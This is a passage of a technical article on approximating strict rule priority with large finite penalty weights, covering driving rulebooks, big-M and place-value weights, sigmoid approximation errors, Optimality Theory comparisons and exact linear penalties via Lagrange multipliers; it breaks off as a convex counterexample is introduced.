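# Approximating strict rule priority with large finite penalty weights

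## Ranked rules, violation measures and weighted sums

Strict rule priority specifies what an automated system should do when it cannot keep all of its rules at once. A designer ranks the rules by importance, and the system accepts any amount of violation of a lower rule to avoid even the slightest extra violation of a higher one. Planners for self-driving cars use such rankings, as do programs that schedule home-care workers or repair crews. Most optimization software, however, minimizes a single number rather than a ranked list of violations. Designers therefore usually multiply each violation by a weight, give the higher rules very large weights, and minimize the sum. This gives exactly the plan that is best under the ranking in some problems, but in others no finite weight is large enough, or a large enough weight interferes with the computation.

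*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that comes up behind a broken-down vehicle blocking its lane. The car has three rules, ranked in this order: avoid collision, make progress, stay in lane. It has to break a rule, because it must either leave its lane to pass or give up progress to stay in it.

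### Violation amounts and rulebooks

To rank plans, a system needs both a ranking of the rules and a measure of how badly each plan breaks each rule. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as a function that assigns a non-negative number, the violation amount, to every possible outcome. Later work has kept this definition. Here r_i denotes the violation amount of rule i, with rule 1 the most important. A plan satisfies rule i if r_i = 0, and a larger r_i means a worse breach.

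The choice of measure matters a good deal. Censi and colleagues, who developed the idea for nuTonomy's self-driving cars, give the example of a 45 km/h speed limit. A trip could score 0 if the car never exceeds the limit and 1 otherwise, but then a car that has to speed for a moment gets the same score if it speeds all the way. They prefer to count the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For lane keeping, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, suggest measuring how far the car reaches into the next lane, so a car that reaches at most 1 metre can score 1 metre. A plan that breaks a rule still counts as possible, because sometimes every available outcome is bad and the car must take the least bad one. For an unavoidable collision with a person, Censi and colleagues propose minimizing the kinetic energy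 transferred to human bodies.

A rulebook is a set of such rules with a priority order among them. One rule may outrank another, two rules may share a rank, or the designer may leave their relative priority unspecified. nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules at the time, and Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups. Changing the order changed the car's path in one of their tests, in which it had to get past a stationary vehicle. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room. With the two rules swapped, the car stayed in its lane and passed too close.

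When every rule has its own rank, the rulebook orders plans lexicographically, as a dictionary orders words. The plan with less violation of rule 1 is better, regardless of the lower-ranked rules. Rule 2 counts only if the plans tie exactly on rule 1, rule 3 only if they also tie on rule 2, and so on. In symbols, plan x is better than plan y if there is some rule k with r_k(x) < r_k(y) and r_i(x) = r_i(y) for every rule i ranked above it. Considering only this case loses little generality. Wongpiromsarn (2026) points out in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* that a designer can refine any rulebook into a complete order without contradicting its existing preferences, and that a plan that is best under the refined order is also best under the original one.

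Halder and colleagues grade the violations in the blocked-lane scene into whole-number levels and compare five plans. From best to worst in lexicographic order, they are:

| Plan | Collision (r_1) | Progress (r_2) | Lane (r_3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, then return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass without returning, smaller lane violation | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Pass without returning, larger lane violation | 0 | 1 | 3 |
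| Stay in the lane and wait | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Stay in the lane and collide | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Waiting fully satisfies two of the three rules but comes fourth, because progress outranks lane keeping. The collision comes last even though it scores slightly better on progress than waiting.

### Solving the rules one at a time

The most direct way to find the best plan is sequential solving, also called the cascade or preemptive method. The planner first minimizes the violation of rule 1 and records the best value. It then minimizes the violation of rule 2 among the plans that achieve that value, and continues down the list, keeping each earlier minimum as a constraint. In the table, the first step rules out the collision, the second rules out waiting, and the third picks the pass that returns to the lane.

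Lexicographic optimization needs no weights. In *Continuity-First Lexicographic Optimization for Home-Care Resource Allocation* (2026), the planner first secures the best possible continuity of care, then the least overtime, then the most compatible match between the parties, so nobody has to decide how many hours of overtime an interruption of care is worth. The weighted version of the planner does need weights, and it used the published setting of 1 for both.

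The drawback of solving for the rules in sequence is that each rule needs its own optimization. Comparing five plans in a table is easy, but a real planner searches a continuum of trajectories, and each step down the list is a complete search with one more constraint than the last. Halder and colleagues ran both approaches with the same underlying solver on 1,750 driving scenarios with twelve ranked rules. Sequential solving took 4.9 seconds on average, while minimizing one combined score took 0.38 seconds. Sequential solving therefore took about thirteen times as long, close to what one would expect from running twelve searches instead of one. A car that replans several times a second cannot wait that long. Sequential solving also has problems unrelated to speed.

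### Weights and exchange rates

The shortcut is to minimize a weighted sum,

w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + ... + w_n r_n + J,

in which each w_i is a positive weight and J is the performance objective, a cost such as travel time or tracking error that matters only after all the rules. J has weight 1. A problem may also have no separate performance objective, as in the blocked-lane scene, and then the lowest rule can take the weight 1.

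Weighted sums are appropriate when a designer is willing to trade one rule against another. Censi and colleagues allow a designer to merge two rules of equal rank by adding them with positive coefficients, which express this willingness. Applying the same formula to rules of unequal rank still permits trades between them, on terms that depend only on the ratios of the weights. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) notes that a weighted sum of two objectives gives the same choices as one objective plus a constant times the other. The ratio w_i / w_j is the exchange rate between a higher rule i and a lower rule j, meaning the amount of violation of rule j that counts as much as one unit of violation of rule i.

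Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car has two collision-free ways past the broken-down vehicle. A wide pass delays it by 1 second and takes it 3 metres into the next lane. A tight pass is slower and delays it by 1.5 seconds, but takes it only 1 metre across. Progress outranks lane keeping, so the wide pass is lexicographically better, by half a second. Let the lane rule have weight 1 per metre and the progress rule weight w per second. The collision term is zero for both plans and drops out. The scores are

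- wide pass: w × 1 + 3
- tight pass: w × 1.5 + 1

At w = 5 the wide pass scores 8 and the tight pass 8.5, so the weighted sum gives the same choice as the ranking. At w = 2 the scores are 5 and 4, so the sum wrongly favours the tight pass. The choice changes at w = 4, where both plans score 7. This threshold is the wide pass's 2-metre loss on the lower rule divided by its 0.5-second gain on the higher one. If the gain were 0.05 seconds, the threshold would be w = 40. The required weight keeps growing as the gain on the higher rule shrinks.

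The weight needed also depends on the units. If the same designer measured lane violations in centimetres and kept their weight at 1, the preferred plan would flip at a weight of 400 instead of 4, even though the plans themselves were the same. A weight of 1,000 can therefore be very large in one model and too small in another.

Designers who want strict priority usually do not calculate the flip for every pair of plans. Instead, they give the more important rule one very large weight, traditionally written M. This is called the big-M penalty. The scheduler in *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) puts completed repair time ahead of travel costs by maximizing M times the repair time minus the travel costs. The paper uses M to enforce this hierarchy, not to explore compromises, and recommends the smallest M that does so. A finite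 M still sets an exchange rate between the two rules, so a violation of the higher rule can be outweighed if the available plans include a large enough gain on the lower one.

### Ranking every pair and finding the best plan

Discussions of penalty weights often conflate two requirements. The stronger is that the weighted sum ranks every pair of plans as the lexicographic order does. The weaker is that the plan with the lowest sum is the lexicographically best one. Weights that meet the weaker requirement are called exact weights. Weights that rank every pair correctly are also exact, but exact weights can rank some pairs incorrectly, as the five plans in the table show.

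Suppose collision has a weight of 1, progress 2 and lane keeping 1. These weights are absurd for a car, since a level of collision adds half as much to the score as a level of delay. Yet the five plans, in the order of the table, score 3, 4, 5, 10 and 9, so the right plan still has the lowest score. The only error is in the last two plans, where colliding (9) scores better than waiting (10). Raising the collision weight to 3 changes the last score to 11 and puts all five plans in the correct order.

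As long as the car can pass, the mistake at the bottom of the ranking does no harm. But if oncoming traffic fills the next lane, the three passing plans disappear and the car must wait or collide. With the original weights, the sum selects the collision. Weights that are exact for one set of options can therefore fail on another, but weights that rank every pair correctly still work when some options are removed.

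Some designers aim at the full ranking. In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022) built a reward whose weights grow exponentially with priority, so that keeping one rule adds more reward than keeping all the lower rules together. They rank trajectories only by which rules each one keeps, so three rules give eight ranks, which finite weights can separate.

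When violation amounts vary continuously, a weighted sum usually cannot reproduce the full ranking. For any finite weight w on the higher rule, the sum misorders two plans that differ by 1 on the lower rule and by less than 1/w on the higher one, in opposite directions. No other formula that gives each plan a single real-number score would work either if every pair of real numbers is a possible pair of violation amounts. Each value of r_1 would need its own interval of scores to hold the plans that differ only in r_2, and these intervals could not overlap. There are uncountably many values of r_1, but the number line has room for only countably many non-overlapping intervals, because each must contain a fraction that no other contains. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024), in *Lexicographic Descent*, trace this impossibility to the economist Gérard Debreu. They add that a large enough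 weight ratio gives the right order for any one pair of plans, but the ratio needed depends on the pair, and in general no finite ratio works for all pairs.

A weighted sum can still find the best plan even if it ranks other plans in the wrong order. Suppose that two rules have violation amounts between 0 and 1, and that a plan exists for every pair of amounts that adds up to at least 1. The lexicographically best plan has r_1 = 0 and r_2 = 1, and any weight above 1 on rule 1 makes it the unique minimum of the weighted sum. With a weight of 10, the plan (0.51, 0.5) scores 5.6 and the plan (0.5, 1) scores 6, so the sum ranks the first plan higher although the second violates rule 1 less. This error doesn't affect the choice, because the optimizer never returns either plan.

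This is an instance of a general result about linear programs, where the objectives and constraints are all linear. A sufficiently large constant N makes the weighted sum and the lexicographic problem have exactly the same optimal solutions. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) calls the result well known, and gives the weights as successive powers of N, with the highest power on the most important objective. In the comparison of the two passes, the necessary weight rose with the loss on the lower rule and fell with the gain on the higher one. Over a whole problem, the necessary weight therefore depends on two quantities. The range R_j of a lower rule is the largest difference in its violation amount between two available choices, and the resolution d_i of a higher rule is the smallest non-zero difference. If the higher rule can improve by arbitrarily small steps,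 there is no positive d_i, and whether exact weights exist depends on the shape of the problem. It remains to determine how large the weights must be for the weighted sum to pick the lexicographically best plan, and how weights of that size affect computation and behaviour.

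## How large the weights must be when violations come in steps

In the comparison of the two passes, the weight on progress had to exceed the wide pass's loss on lane keeping divided by its gain on progress. To choose one set of weights for a whole problem, a designer has to do this calculation for the least favourable pair of plans, where one plan is better on the higher rule by the smallest possible amount and worse on every lower rule by the largest possible amount. If violations come in steps, the smallest possible difference is greater than zero, so the calculation gives a finite weight.

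### A bound from range and resolution

Take n rules with resolutions d_i and ranges R_i. The weighted sum ranks every pair of plans in lexicographic order if every rule i satisfies

w_i d_i > w_(i+1) R_(i+1) + ... + w_n R_n.

The left side is the smallest change in the score that a difference on rule i can cause. Each term on the right is the largest change that one lower rule can cause, and adding them covers the case in which all the lower rules favour the same plan. If the problem has a separate performance objective J, its range also goes on the right, with weight 1. J needs no minimum step size because nothing ranks below it, so it can be a continuous quantity such as travel time or tracking error.

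To see why the condition is enough, suppose that plan x is lexicographically better than plan y, and let k be the highest-ranked rule on which they differ. The rules above k add the same amount to both scores. On rule k, plan y has the larger violation by at least d_k, which puts its score at least w_k d_k above that of x. Plan y may do better on the lower rules, but on each lower rule j it can win back at most w_j R_j. The score of y minus the score of x is therefore at least

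w_k d_k − (w_(k+1) R_(k+1) + ... + w_n R_n),

which the condition makes positive. The argument works for any pair, so these weights meet the stronger of the two requirements, and they remain exact when some plans drop out.

In the two-pass example, the resolution of progress is 0.5 seconds and the range of lane keeping is 2 metres, so the condition gives the same threshold as before, w > 4. The threshold adjusts to a change of units because the range and resolution are measured in those units.

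A designer rarely knows d_i and R_i exactly, but a cautious estimate is enough. Overestimating a range or underestimating a resolution only makes the weights larger than necessary. The range measures how much violations differ between plans, so it can be much smaller than the violations themselves. If every available plan breaks a rule by at least 100 units, those 100 units add the same amount to every score and don't affect the comparison.

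The condition is sufficient but often not necessary. Among the five plans in the blocked-lane scene, progress has a range of 4 levels and lane keeping a range of 3. With whole-number weights and a weight of 1 on lane keeping, the bound requires at least 4 on progress and at least 20 on collision. Yet weights of 3 on collision, 2 on progress and 1 on lane keeping already put the five plans in the correct order. The bound is higher because it covers the case where a colliding plan beats a collision-free one by four levels of progress and three levels of lane keeping. No pair among the five plans differs by that much, since the colliding plan beats waiting by one level of progress and beats the passes only on lane keeping. If every combination of violation amounts were available, such a pair would exist and the condition would also be necessary.

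### Whole-number violations and place value

When violation amounts are whole numbers, every resolution is 1 and the weights have a simple formula. Give the lowest rule weight 1. The smallest whole number that satisfies the bound for a higher rule is one more than the right side:

w_i = 1 + w_(i+1) R_(i+1) + w_(i+2) R_(i+2) + ... + w_n R_n.

The same formula for the next rule down is

w_(i+1) = 1 + w_(i+2) R_(i+2) + ... + w_n R_n.

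Subtracting the second line from the first leaves w_i − w_(i+1) = w_(i+1) R_(i+1), so w_i = w_(i+1) (R_(i+1) + 1). Each weight is the weight below it multiplied by the number of levels of the rule below it, counting zero. Repeating the step down to the lowest rule gives

w_i = (R_(i+1) + 1) × (R_(i+2) + 1) × ... × (R_n + 1).

Halder and colleagues' scale for the blocked lane has a highest level of 1 for collision, 6 for progress and 3 for lane keeping. Lane keeping has a weight of 1, progress 3 + 1 = 4, and collision (6 + 1) × (3 + 1) = 28. The worst plan without a collision scores 6 × 4 + 3 = 27, one less than a plan whose only violation is a collision. These are the smallest whole-number weights that order every combination of levels. Fractional weights can be slightly smaller, such as 22 for collision, 3.1 for progress and 1 for lane keeping.

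The weights work like place value in a number system. In the decimal number 352, the digits have weights 100, 10 and 1, and a larger hundreds digit always makes a larger number because the lower digits can add at most 99. The base can differ from place to place, as in times written in days, hours and minutes. An hour counts for 60 minutes and a day for 24 × 60 = 1,440, because minutes stop at 59 and hours at 23. In the blocked-lane scene, the three rules have 2 × 7 × 4 = 56 combinations of levels, and their scores are the whole numbers from 0 to 55, each used once.

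Place value fails when a digit is too large for its place. Suppose a plan could reach lane level 5 with the same weights. At progress level 1 it would score 4 + 5 = 9, while a plan with progress level 2 and no lane violation would score 8. The second plan would be chosen for its lower score, although the first is better on the higher rule. This happens because the lane penalty of 5 exceeds the 4 points between adjacent progress levels.

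### Weights from bit shifting

Halder and colleagues use place value in binary, the form in which computers store whole numbers. Their method reserves enough binary digits, or bits, for each rule to hold its highest level m_i, which takes log2(m_i + 1) bits, rounded up. Collision needs one bit for the levels 0 and 1, progress needs three for the levels 0 to 6, and lane keeping needs two for the levels 0 to 3. The weight of a rule is 2 raised to the total number of bits reserved for the rules below it, which gives 2^5 = 32 for collision, 2^2 = 4 for progress and 2^0 = 1 for lane keeping. Multiplying a level by its weight shifts its bits to the left, past the bits of the lower rules.

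| Plan | Levels | Score with 28, 4, 1 | Score with 32, 4, 1 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, then return to the lane | 0, 1, 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 001 01 |
| Pass without returning, smaller lane violation | 0, 1, 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 001 10 |
| Pass without returning, larger lane violation | 0, 1, 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 001 11 |
| Stay in the lane and wait | 0, 5, 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 101 00 |
| Stay in the lane and collide | 1, 4, 0 | 44 | 48 | 1 100 00 |

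Both sets of weights give the lexicographic order. They differ only in the weight on collision, because three bits can encode eight levels of progress and the rule uses seven. Scores from 28 to 31 therefore never occur under bit shifting.

Halder and colleagues prove as a lemma that, in general, one plan's score is less than or equal to another's if and only if its list of levels is lexicographically at least as good. The proof is similar to that of the bound above. At the first rule where two plans differ, their levels differ by at least 1, so that rule contributes a score difference of at least its weight, 2^B, where B is the number of bits below it. The lower rules can offset at most 2^B − 1, the largest number that B bits can hold.

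The levels come from sorting a continuous violation amount into intervals. Level 0 is reserved for zero violation, so any violation, however small, is at least level 1. The top interval has no upper end, so it covers arbitrarily large violations. Sorting fixes both quantities in the bound in advance, since the resolution is 1 and the range is at most m_i. However, rounding can reverse the order of two plans whose violations fall into the same interval.

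In the experiments by Halder and colleagues with twelve rules, the two highest rules had only the levels 0 and 1, and the other ten had levels from 0 to 31. Each of those ten fills exactly five bits, so bit shifting gives the top rule a weight of 2^51, or about 2.3 × 10^15. The place-value formula gives the same number because 32 is a power of two. If each of the ten rules had one more level, place value would raise the top weight by about 36 percent, while bit shifting would need a sixth bit for each rule and multiply the top weight by 1,024. Halder and colleagues do not regard such numbers as an obstacle, since software for whole numbers of any size is widely available.

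### Rules that a plan either keeps or breaks

If each rule has only the levels 0 and 1, the place-value weights are powers of two: 1 for the lowest rule, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. The reward that Veer and colleagues built in 2022 is close to this, with an extra term to separate plans that keep the same rules. Because it is a reward, the best plan has the highest value. Each rule i has a robustness ρ_i, which is negative if the plan breaks the rule and grows with the margin by which the plan keeps it. With N rules and a constant a, the reward is

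a^N step(ρ_1) + a^(N−1) step(ρ_2) + ... + a step(ρ_N) + the average of all ρ_i.

The function step(ρ_i) is 1 if the plan keeps rule i and 0 if the plan breaks it. A plan's rank depends only on which rules it keeps. Veer and colleagues prove that if a > 2 and every ρ_i lies between −a/2 and a/2, a plan with a better rank always has a higher reward.

The range-and-resolution bound explains why this works. Each step has height 1, and the average robustness plays the part of the performance objective, with a range of at most a. Rule i has weight a^(N−i+1), and all the lower rules together have weight

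a + a^2 + ... + a^(N−i) = (a^(N−i+1) − a) / (a − 1).

Since a − 1 is greater than 1, this sum is less than a^(N−i+1) − a for every rule except the lowest. So keeping rule i is worth more than keeping all the lower rules and having the best possible average robustness combined.

The lowest rule needs a separate argument. Its weight, a, equals the largest conceivable difference in average robustness, so the bound alone allows a tie. The published proof wrongly states a strict inequality here, where the two sides are equal. The theorem still holds, because a plan that keeps the lowest rule also has the higher robustness on that rule, so the other plan's average robustness cannot be higher by the full amount a. The same reasoning shows that a = 2 would be enough. With a below 2, the guarantee fails once the list of rules is long enough.

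Yes/no rules need only modest weights. Veer and colleagues set a = 2.01, so the weights for the six rules in their road tests run from about 2 to about 66. A car going too fast to stop behind a stationary vehicle crossed a dashed line into the next lane if there was a gap. If there was no gap, it used the shoulder, breaking the higher-ranked rule against crossing a solid line. A slower car stopped and broke the minimum-speed rule, which ranks below both line rules. The planner followed the ranking in all these cases.

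### What happens when the step becomes a slope

The theorem does not cover the reward the planner used in those tests. A step function is flat on both sides of its jump, so it gives a gradient-based optimizer no direction for improving a plan. Veer and colleagues replaced step(ρ_i) with the sigmoid 1 / (1 + e^(−cρ_i)), an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and becomes steeper as the constant c grows. They describe the sigmoid as an approximation, and with it the reward no longer guarantees the ranking.

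Two rules are enough to show the failure, with a = 2.01 and c = 30, the values Veer and colleagues chose for their plot of a two-rule reward. Plan A, which the ranking favours, barely keeps rule 1, with a robustness of +0.01, and breaks rule 2, at −1. Plan B barely breaks rule 1, at −0.01, and keeps rule 2, at +1.

| Part of the reward | Plan A (+0.01, −1) | Plan B (−0.01, +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1, weight 2.01^2 | 2.32 | 1.72 |
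| Rule 2, weight 2.01 | 0.00 | 2.01 |
| Average robustness | −0.495 | 0.495 |
| Total | 1.83 | 4.22 |

Plan B wins by a wide margin even though it breaks the more important rule. With true steps, the totals would be about 3.5 for plan A and 2.5 for plan B, which would rank the plans correctly.

This happens because a true step puts a difference of 1 between keeping rule 1 and breaking it, while the sigmoid puts a much smaller difference between them near the boundary. The sigmoid is 0.574 at +0.01 and 0.426 at −0.01, a difference of only 0.15, so a weight that was large enough for the true step is too small here. The difference shrinks to zero as the two plans approach the boundary from either side.

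For plans like these, with rule 2 at −1 and +1, the order is wrong whenever the robustness on rule 1 is within about 0.06 of zero. Raising c to 300 narrows this band to about 0.006, but no finite c eliminates it, and a steeper sigmoid is flatter away from zero, which removes the gradient it was meant to supply. The mistakes stay close to the boundary. In the road tests, the collision rule keeps the car outside a 10 by 4 metre zone around every other vehicle, so a slightly negative robustness means clipping the edge of the zone rather than hitting the vehicle. But the best plans often lie near such an edge, because keeping a greater distance usually means doing worse on the lower-priority rules.

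### Without a smallest step or a largest violation

With two rules, the bound is w_1 > w_2 R_2 / d_1, where d_1 is the smallest step in violations of the higher-priority rule and R_2 is the range of violations of the other. The required weight is therefore inversely proportional to d_1. Suppose that progress takes priority over lane keeping, and that lane violations range over 3 metres, with weight 1 per metre. If the planner records delays to a tenth of a second, the weight on progress must exceed 30 per second. This threshold rises to 300 if delays are recorded to a hundredth of a second, and to 3,000 for a thousandth. If delays vary continuously and every combination with a lane violation is possible, there is no smallest step, and no finite weight ranks all the plans correctly.

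Longer lists of rules need larger weights, because each rule multiplies the weights above it by its number of steps plus one. With five rules that each have 100 steps between their smallest and largest violation, the place-value weight of the top rule is 101^4, or about 100 million. With 1,000 steps each, it is about a trillion.

A finite list of plans always has a smallest nonzero difference in violation, so suitable weights always exist for it, but that difference can be tiny. Suppose a planner draws 1,000 plans whose violation amounts are distributed uniformly at random over a rule's range. The smallest gap between two amounts is then about a millionth of that range on average, and with 10,000 plans it is about a hundred-millionth. A weight that ranks every pair correctly in one sample may well be too small for the next.

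The required weight also grows without limit if a lower rule has no largest violation. A rule that counts late visits over an open-ended schedule has steps of 1 and no maximum. If one breach of the higher rule can prevent any number of late visits, then whatever the weights are, the breach gives a lower weighted sum once it prevents enough of them.

### The same bound in linguistics

Linguists met this problem when they compared two theories of grammar, Optimality Theory and Harmonic Grammar. In both, the form a word takes is the one that best satisfies a set of constraints. Optimality Theory ranks the constraints strictly, while Harmonic Grammar adds up weighted violations. Tesar (2007), in *A Comparison of Lexicographic and Linear Numeric Optimization Using Violation Difference Ratios*, considers a form with one violation of a higher constraint and a rival with x violations of a lower one.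 The first form always loses under strict ranking, but it wins under weighting once x exceeds the ratio of the higher constraint's weight to the lower one's. No fixed weights can therefore reproduce the ranking for unlimited x. If the set of forms is finite, the number of violations has a maximum, so suitable weights exist.

*OT grammars don't count, but make errors* (Biró 2017) examines weights that are successive powers of a number q. Biró credits the linguists Alan Prince and Paul Smolensky with showing that such weights reproduce the strict ranking if q is at least one more than the largest number of violations of any constraint. In Biró's example, one form violates the lower constraint four times and its rival violates the higher constraint once. With q = 3, the weights are 9 and 3, so the first form's penalty is 12, its rival's is 9, and the rival wrongly wins. With q = 5, the weights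 are 25 and 5, the penalties are 20 and 25, and the first form correctly wins.

Biró then proves that a grammar needs no overall limit on violations if q may depend on the word. For each word, any q greater than one plus the largest violation count of the correct form selects that form, however many violations its rivals have. The reason also applies to planners. Violation amounts cannot be negative, so a rival can improve on the best plan's lower rules only by removing violations that the best plan has. A designer who only needs to find the best plan, not rank every pair, can therefore replace each range R_j in the bound with the best plan's own violation of rule j. In the blocked-lane scene the best plan has levels 0, 1 and 1, so weights of 4, 2 and 1 select it even against rivals with unlimited violations. However, the designer needs to know the best plan's violations beforehand, or at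 least an upper limit on them.

Some problems need even less caution than this. Tesar discusses a word, /bantat/, with two consonants that could each close a syllable. One constraint counts closed syllables and the other counts deleted consonants. Deleting a consonant always removes exactly one violation of the first constraint and adds exactly one of the second. If avoiding closed syllables ranks higher, any weight above 1 on that constraint gives the right result, however many such consonants the word has. The number of violations has no limit, but the weight only has to exceed the fixed rate at which violations of one constraint replace violations of the other.

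### When a different score can represent the order

When both violation amounts vary continuously, no real-valued score, whether a weighted sum or any other formula, can represent lexicographic order over all pairs (r_1, r_2). This follows from the interval argument given earlier, known as Debreu's theorem. The proofs in *Construction of Numerical Functions*, a chapter of the textbook *Foundations of Measurement*, and in Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* need only two values of r_2, such as 0 and 1, because the scores of (r_1, 0) and (r_1, 1) mark the ends of a separate interval for each r_1. A score is therefore impossible even when the higher rule is continuous and the lower rule is yes/no, so limiting the lower rule's violations does not help.

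If violations of the higher rule come in whole numbers but violations of the lower rule are continuous and have no upper limit, no weighted sum works, because a large enough violation of the lower rule can outweigh a full step on the higher one whatever the fixed weights are. The nonlinear score r_1 + r_2 / (1 + r_2) does work. Its second term rises with r_2 but always stays below 1, so it can never make up for a full step on rule 1.

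A score that ranks the plans correctly can also exist when no suitable weights do. Georg Cantor showed in 1895 that if the items in an order can be listed in a sequence, some function assigns them numbers that preserve the order. Each new item in the list gets a number between those of its nearest neighbours so far, or beyond the last number if it falls at either end. If r_1 can be any fraction and r_2 is 0 or 1, the plans can be listed and a score exists, but no finite weight on rule 1 works, because two fractions can be arbitrarily close. Such a score is of little use to most planners. Penlington and colleagues point out that exact scores for a lexicographic order are in general discontinuous, which rules out standard gradient-based solvers.

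## Continuous violations: why linear penalties can be exact and squared ones cannot

Finite weights can be enough to find the best plan even when violations can be arbitrarily small. With a linear penalty, which is proportional to the violation, the weight needed depends on how much a plan can gain elsewhere per unit of extra violation. If this ratio has an upper limit, any weight above that limit makes the penalty for even the smallest extra violation larger than the gain. This fails for a squared penalty, which adds almost nothing to the score while the violation is small.

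### One limit and a constant gain

Suppose a rule requires x to be at most 0, where x is, for example, a car's speed minus the speed limit. Each unit of excess improves the performance objective by p, so J = −px. Physical limits keep x from exceeding 10. The lexicographically best choice is x = 0.

With a linear penalty of weight w, the score for positive x is (w − p)x. If w is greater than p, the score rises with x, so the optimizer chooses x = 0. If w is less than p, the score falls with x, so the optimizer chooses x = 10. If w equals p, every x from 0 to 10 has the same score, so x = 0 is one of many best choices.

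With a squared penalty, the score is −px + wx². Its slope is −p + 2wx, which is zero at x = p/(2w). This is positive for every finite w, so the optimizer always chooses some violation. For p = 6, the two penalties give:

| Weight w | x with a linear penalty | x with a squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 6,000 | 0 | 0.0005 |

The first row shows a disadvantage of the linear penalty. Just below the threshold, it allows the largest possible violation, while the squared penalty allows a moderate one.

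With a linear penalty, any finite weight above p is enough here, because the gain from a violation is always p times its size. A violation of 0.001, for example, gains only 0.001p. The ratio was also fixed for Tesar's consonants, where one violation replaced another at a constant rate. The range-and-resolution bound would still require an infinite weight here, since excess speed has no smallest step.

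### Multipliers as thresholds

The number p is the rate at which the rest of the objective improves for each unit the limit is relaxed, measured at the best compliant solution. It is called the limit's multiplier, Lagrange multiplier or shadow price.

The gain per unit of violation need not be constant. With J = (x − 5)² and the same limit, the best compliant choice is x = 0, where J = 25. Relaxing the limit by 1 lowers J to 16, a gain of 9. Relaxing it by 0.1 lowers J to 24.01, a gain of 0.99, or 9.9 per unit. The rate approaches 10 as the relaxation shrinks, so the multiplier is 10. Larger violations gain less per unit, so a linear weight above 10 rules out violations of any size.

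*Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), a paper on supervised fine-tuning, states the general condition for an objective f and several limits g_a(x) ≤ 0. Let x* be a best compliant choice. Suppose that there are non-negative multipliers λ_a, equal to zero for every limit that x* satisfies with room to spare, such that for every x

f(x) + the sum of λ_a g_a(x) ≥ f(x*).

If every weight w_a is strictly greater than λ_a, the choices that minimize f(x) plus the sum of w_a max(0, g_a(x)) are exactly the best compliant choices.

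The linear penalty max(0, g_a) is never less than g_a, and each weight is greater than its multiplier. The penalized score of any x is therefore at least the left side of the inequality, which is at least f(x*). If x violates a limit, the weighted penalty for that limit is strictly greater than its multiplier term, so the score is strictly above f(x*). Since x* scores exactly f(x*), no violating choice can be a minimum. All penalties are zero for compliant choices, so among them the optimizer minimizes f.

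A weight must strictly exceed its multiplier only to rule out ties. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025), on inferring a controller's objective from its behaviour, requires only that each weight be at least as large as its multiplier. When they are equal, the constrained solution still minimizes the penalized problem, but other plans may score equally well, as the values from 0 to 10 do at w = p.

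Engineers use this result in model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out the first step. A disturbance can leave the system in a state from which no plan meets all the limits, so an optimizer with hard limits has no solution to return. Linear penalties avoid this, and *A Parallel Vector-form LDLᵀ Decomposition* (2024) notes that weights above the multipliers recover the hard-limited solution whenever one exists. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) combines a linear and a squared penalty. The combination is exact if the linear part is large enough. The squared part has zero slope at the limit, so it does not affect how large the linear part must be.

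Calculating the threshold can be difficult because the multiplier depends on the state from which the controller plans. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) requires a weight above the largest multiplier over all states the controller may face. Finding that maximum is a nonconvex problem, and an explicit description of the set of states is not always available.

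### Why linear programs always have exact weights

If a linear program has a bounded set of plans, that set has flat sides and finitely many corners, like a polygon. As mentioned earlier, Sherali and Soyster (1983) proved in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* that successive powers of a large enough constant M give exact weights for such programs. Cococcioni, Pappalardo and Sergeyev, in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Linear Programming using Grossone Methodology*, call this a powerful theoretical result.

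The range-and-resolution bound explains why M exists. A weighted sum of linear objectives always has a minimum at a corner. Violation amounts vary continuously along the sides, but there are finitely many corners, so each rule has a smallest non-zero difference in violation between corners. Minimizing the weighted sum therefore gives the best plan if the weights rank all the corners correctly, even though they may misrank plans in between.

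In an invented example, the pairs of violation amounts (r_1, r_2) fill a polygon with corners (0, 4), (0.5, 1), (3, 0) and (3, 4). The lexicographically best corner is (0, 4). With weight 1 on rule 2 and weight w on rule 1, it scores 4 and the corner (0.5, 1) scores 0.5w + 1, so (0, 4) has the lower score if w is greater than 6. This threshold is the steepness of the side between the two corners, where r_2 falls by 3 as r_1 rises by 0.5. The bound from range and resolution is higher, at 4/0.5 = 8.

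Sherali (1982) extended the work on the linear case in *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs*. According to *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026), Sherali's paper proves that exact weights exist, describes the full set of them and gives two ways to construct them.

However, M can be hard to find even when we know it exists. A cube in 50 dimensions has about 10^15 corners, so a planner cannot list them all to find the smallest difference. Cococcioni and colleagues warn that finding a suitable M and then solving the weighted problem can take longer than sequential solving. But enforcing priorities does not always require solving a long sequence of problems. In *Linear MPC with Optimal Prioritized Infeasibility Handling*, Vada, Slupphaug and colleagues find the best prioritized relaxation of a controller's limits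 by solving a single linear program online, in addition to the usual planning problem.

### A convex problem with no exact weights

Outside linear programming, exact weights may not exist. Hajieghrary and colleagues credit Sherali and Soyster with counterexamples in which no finite weights give the lexicographic solution. A disc shows how this can happen.

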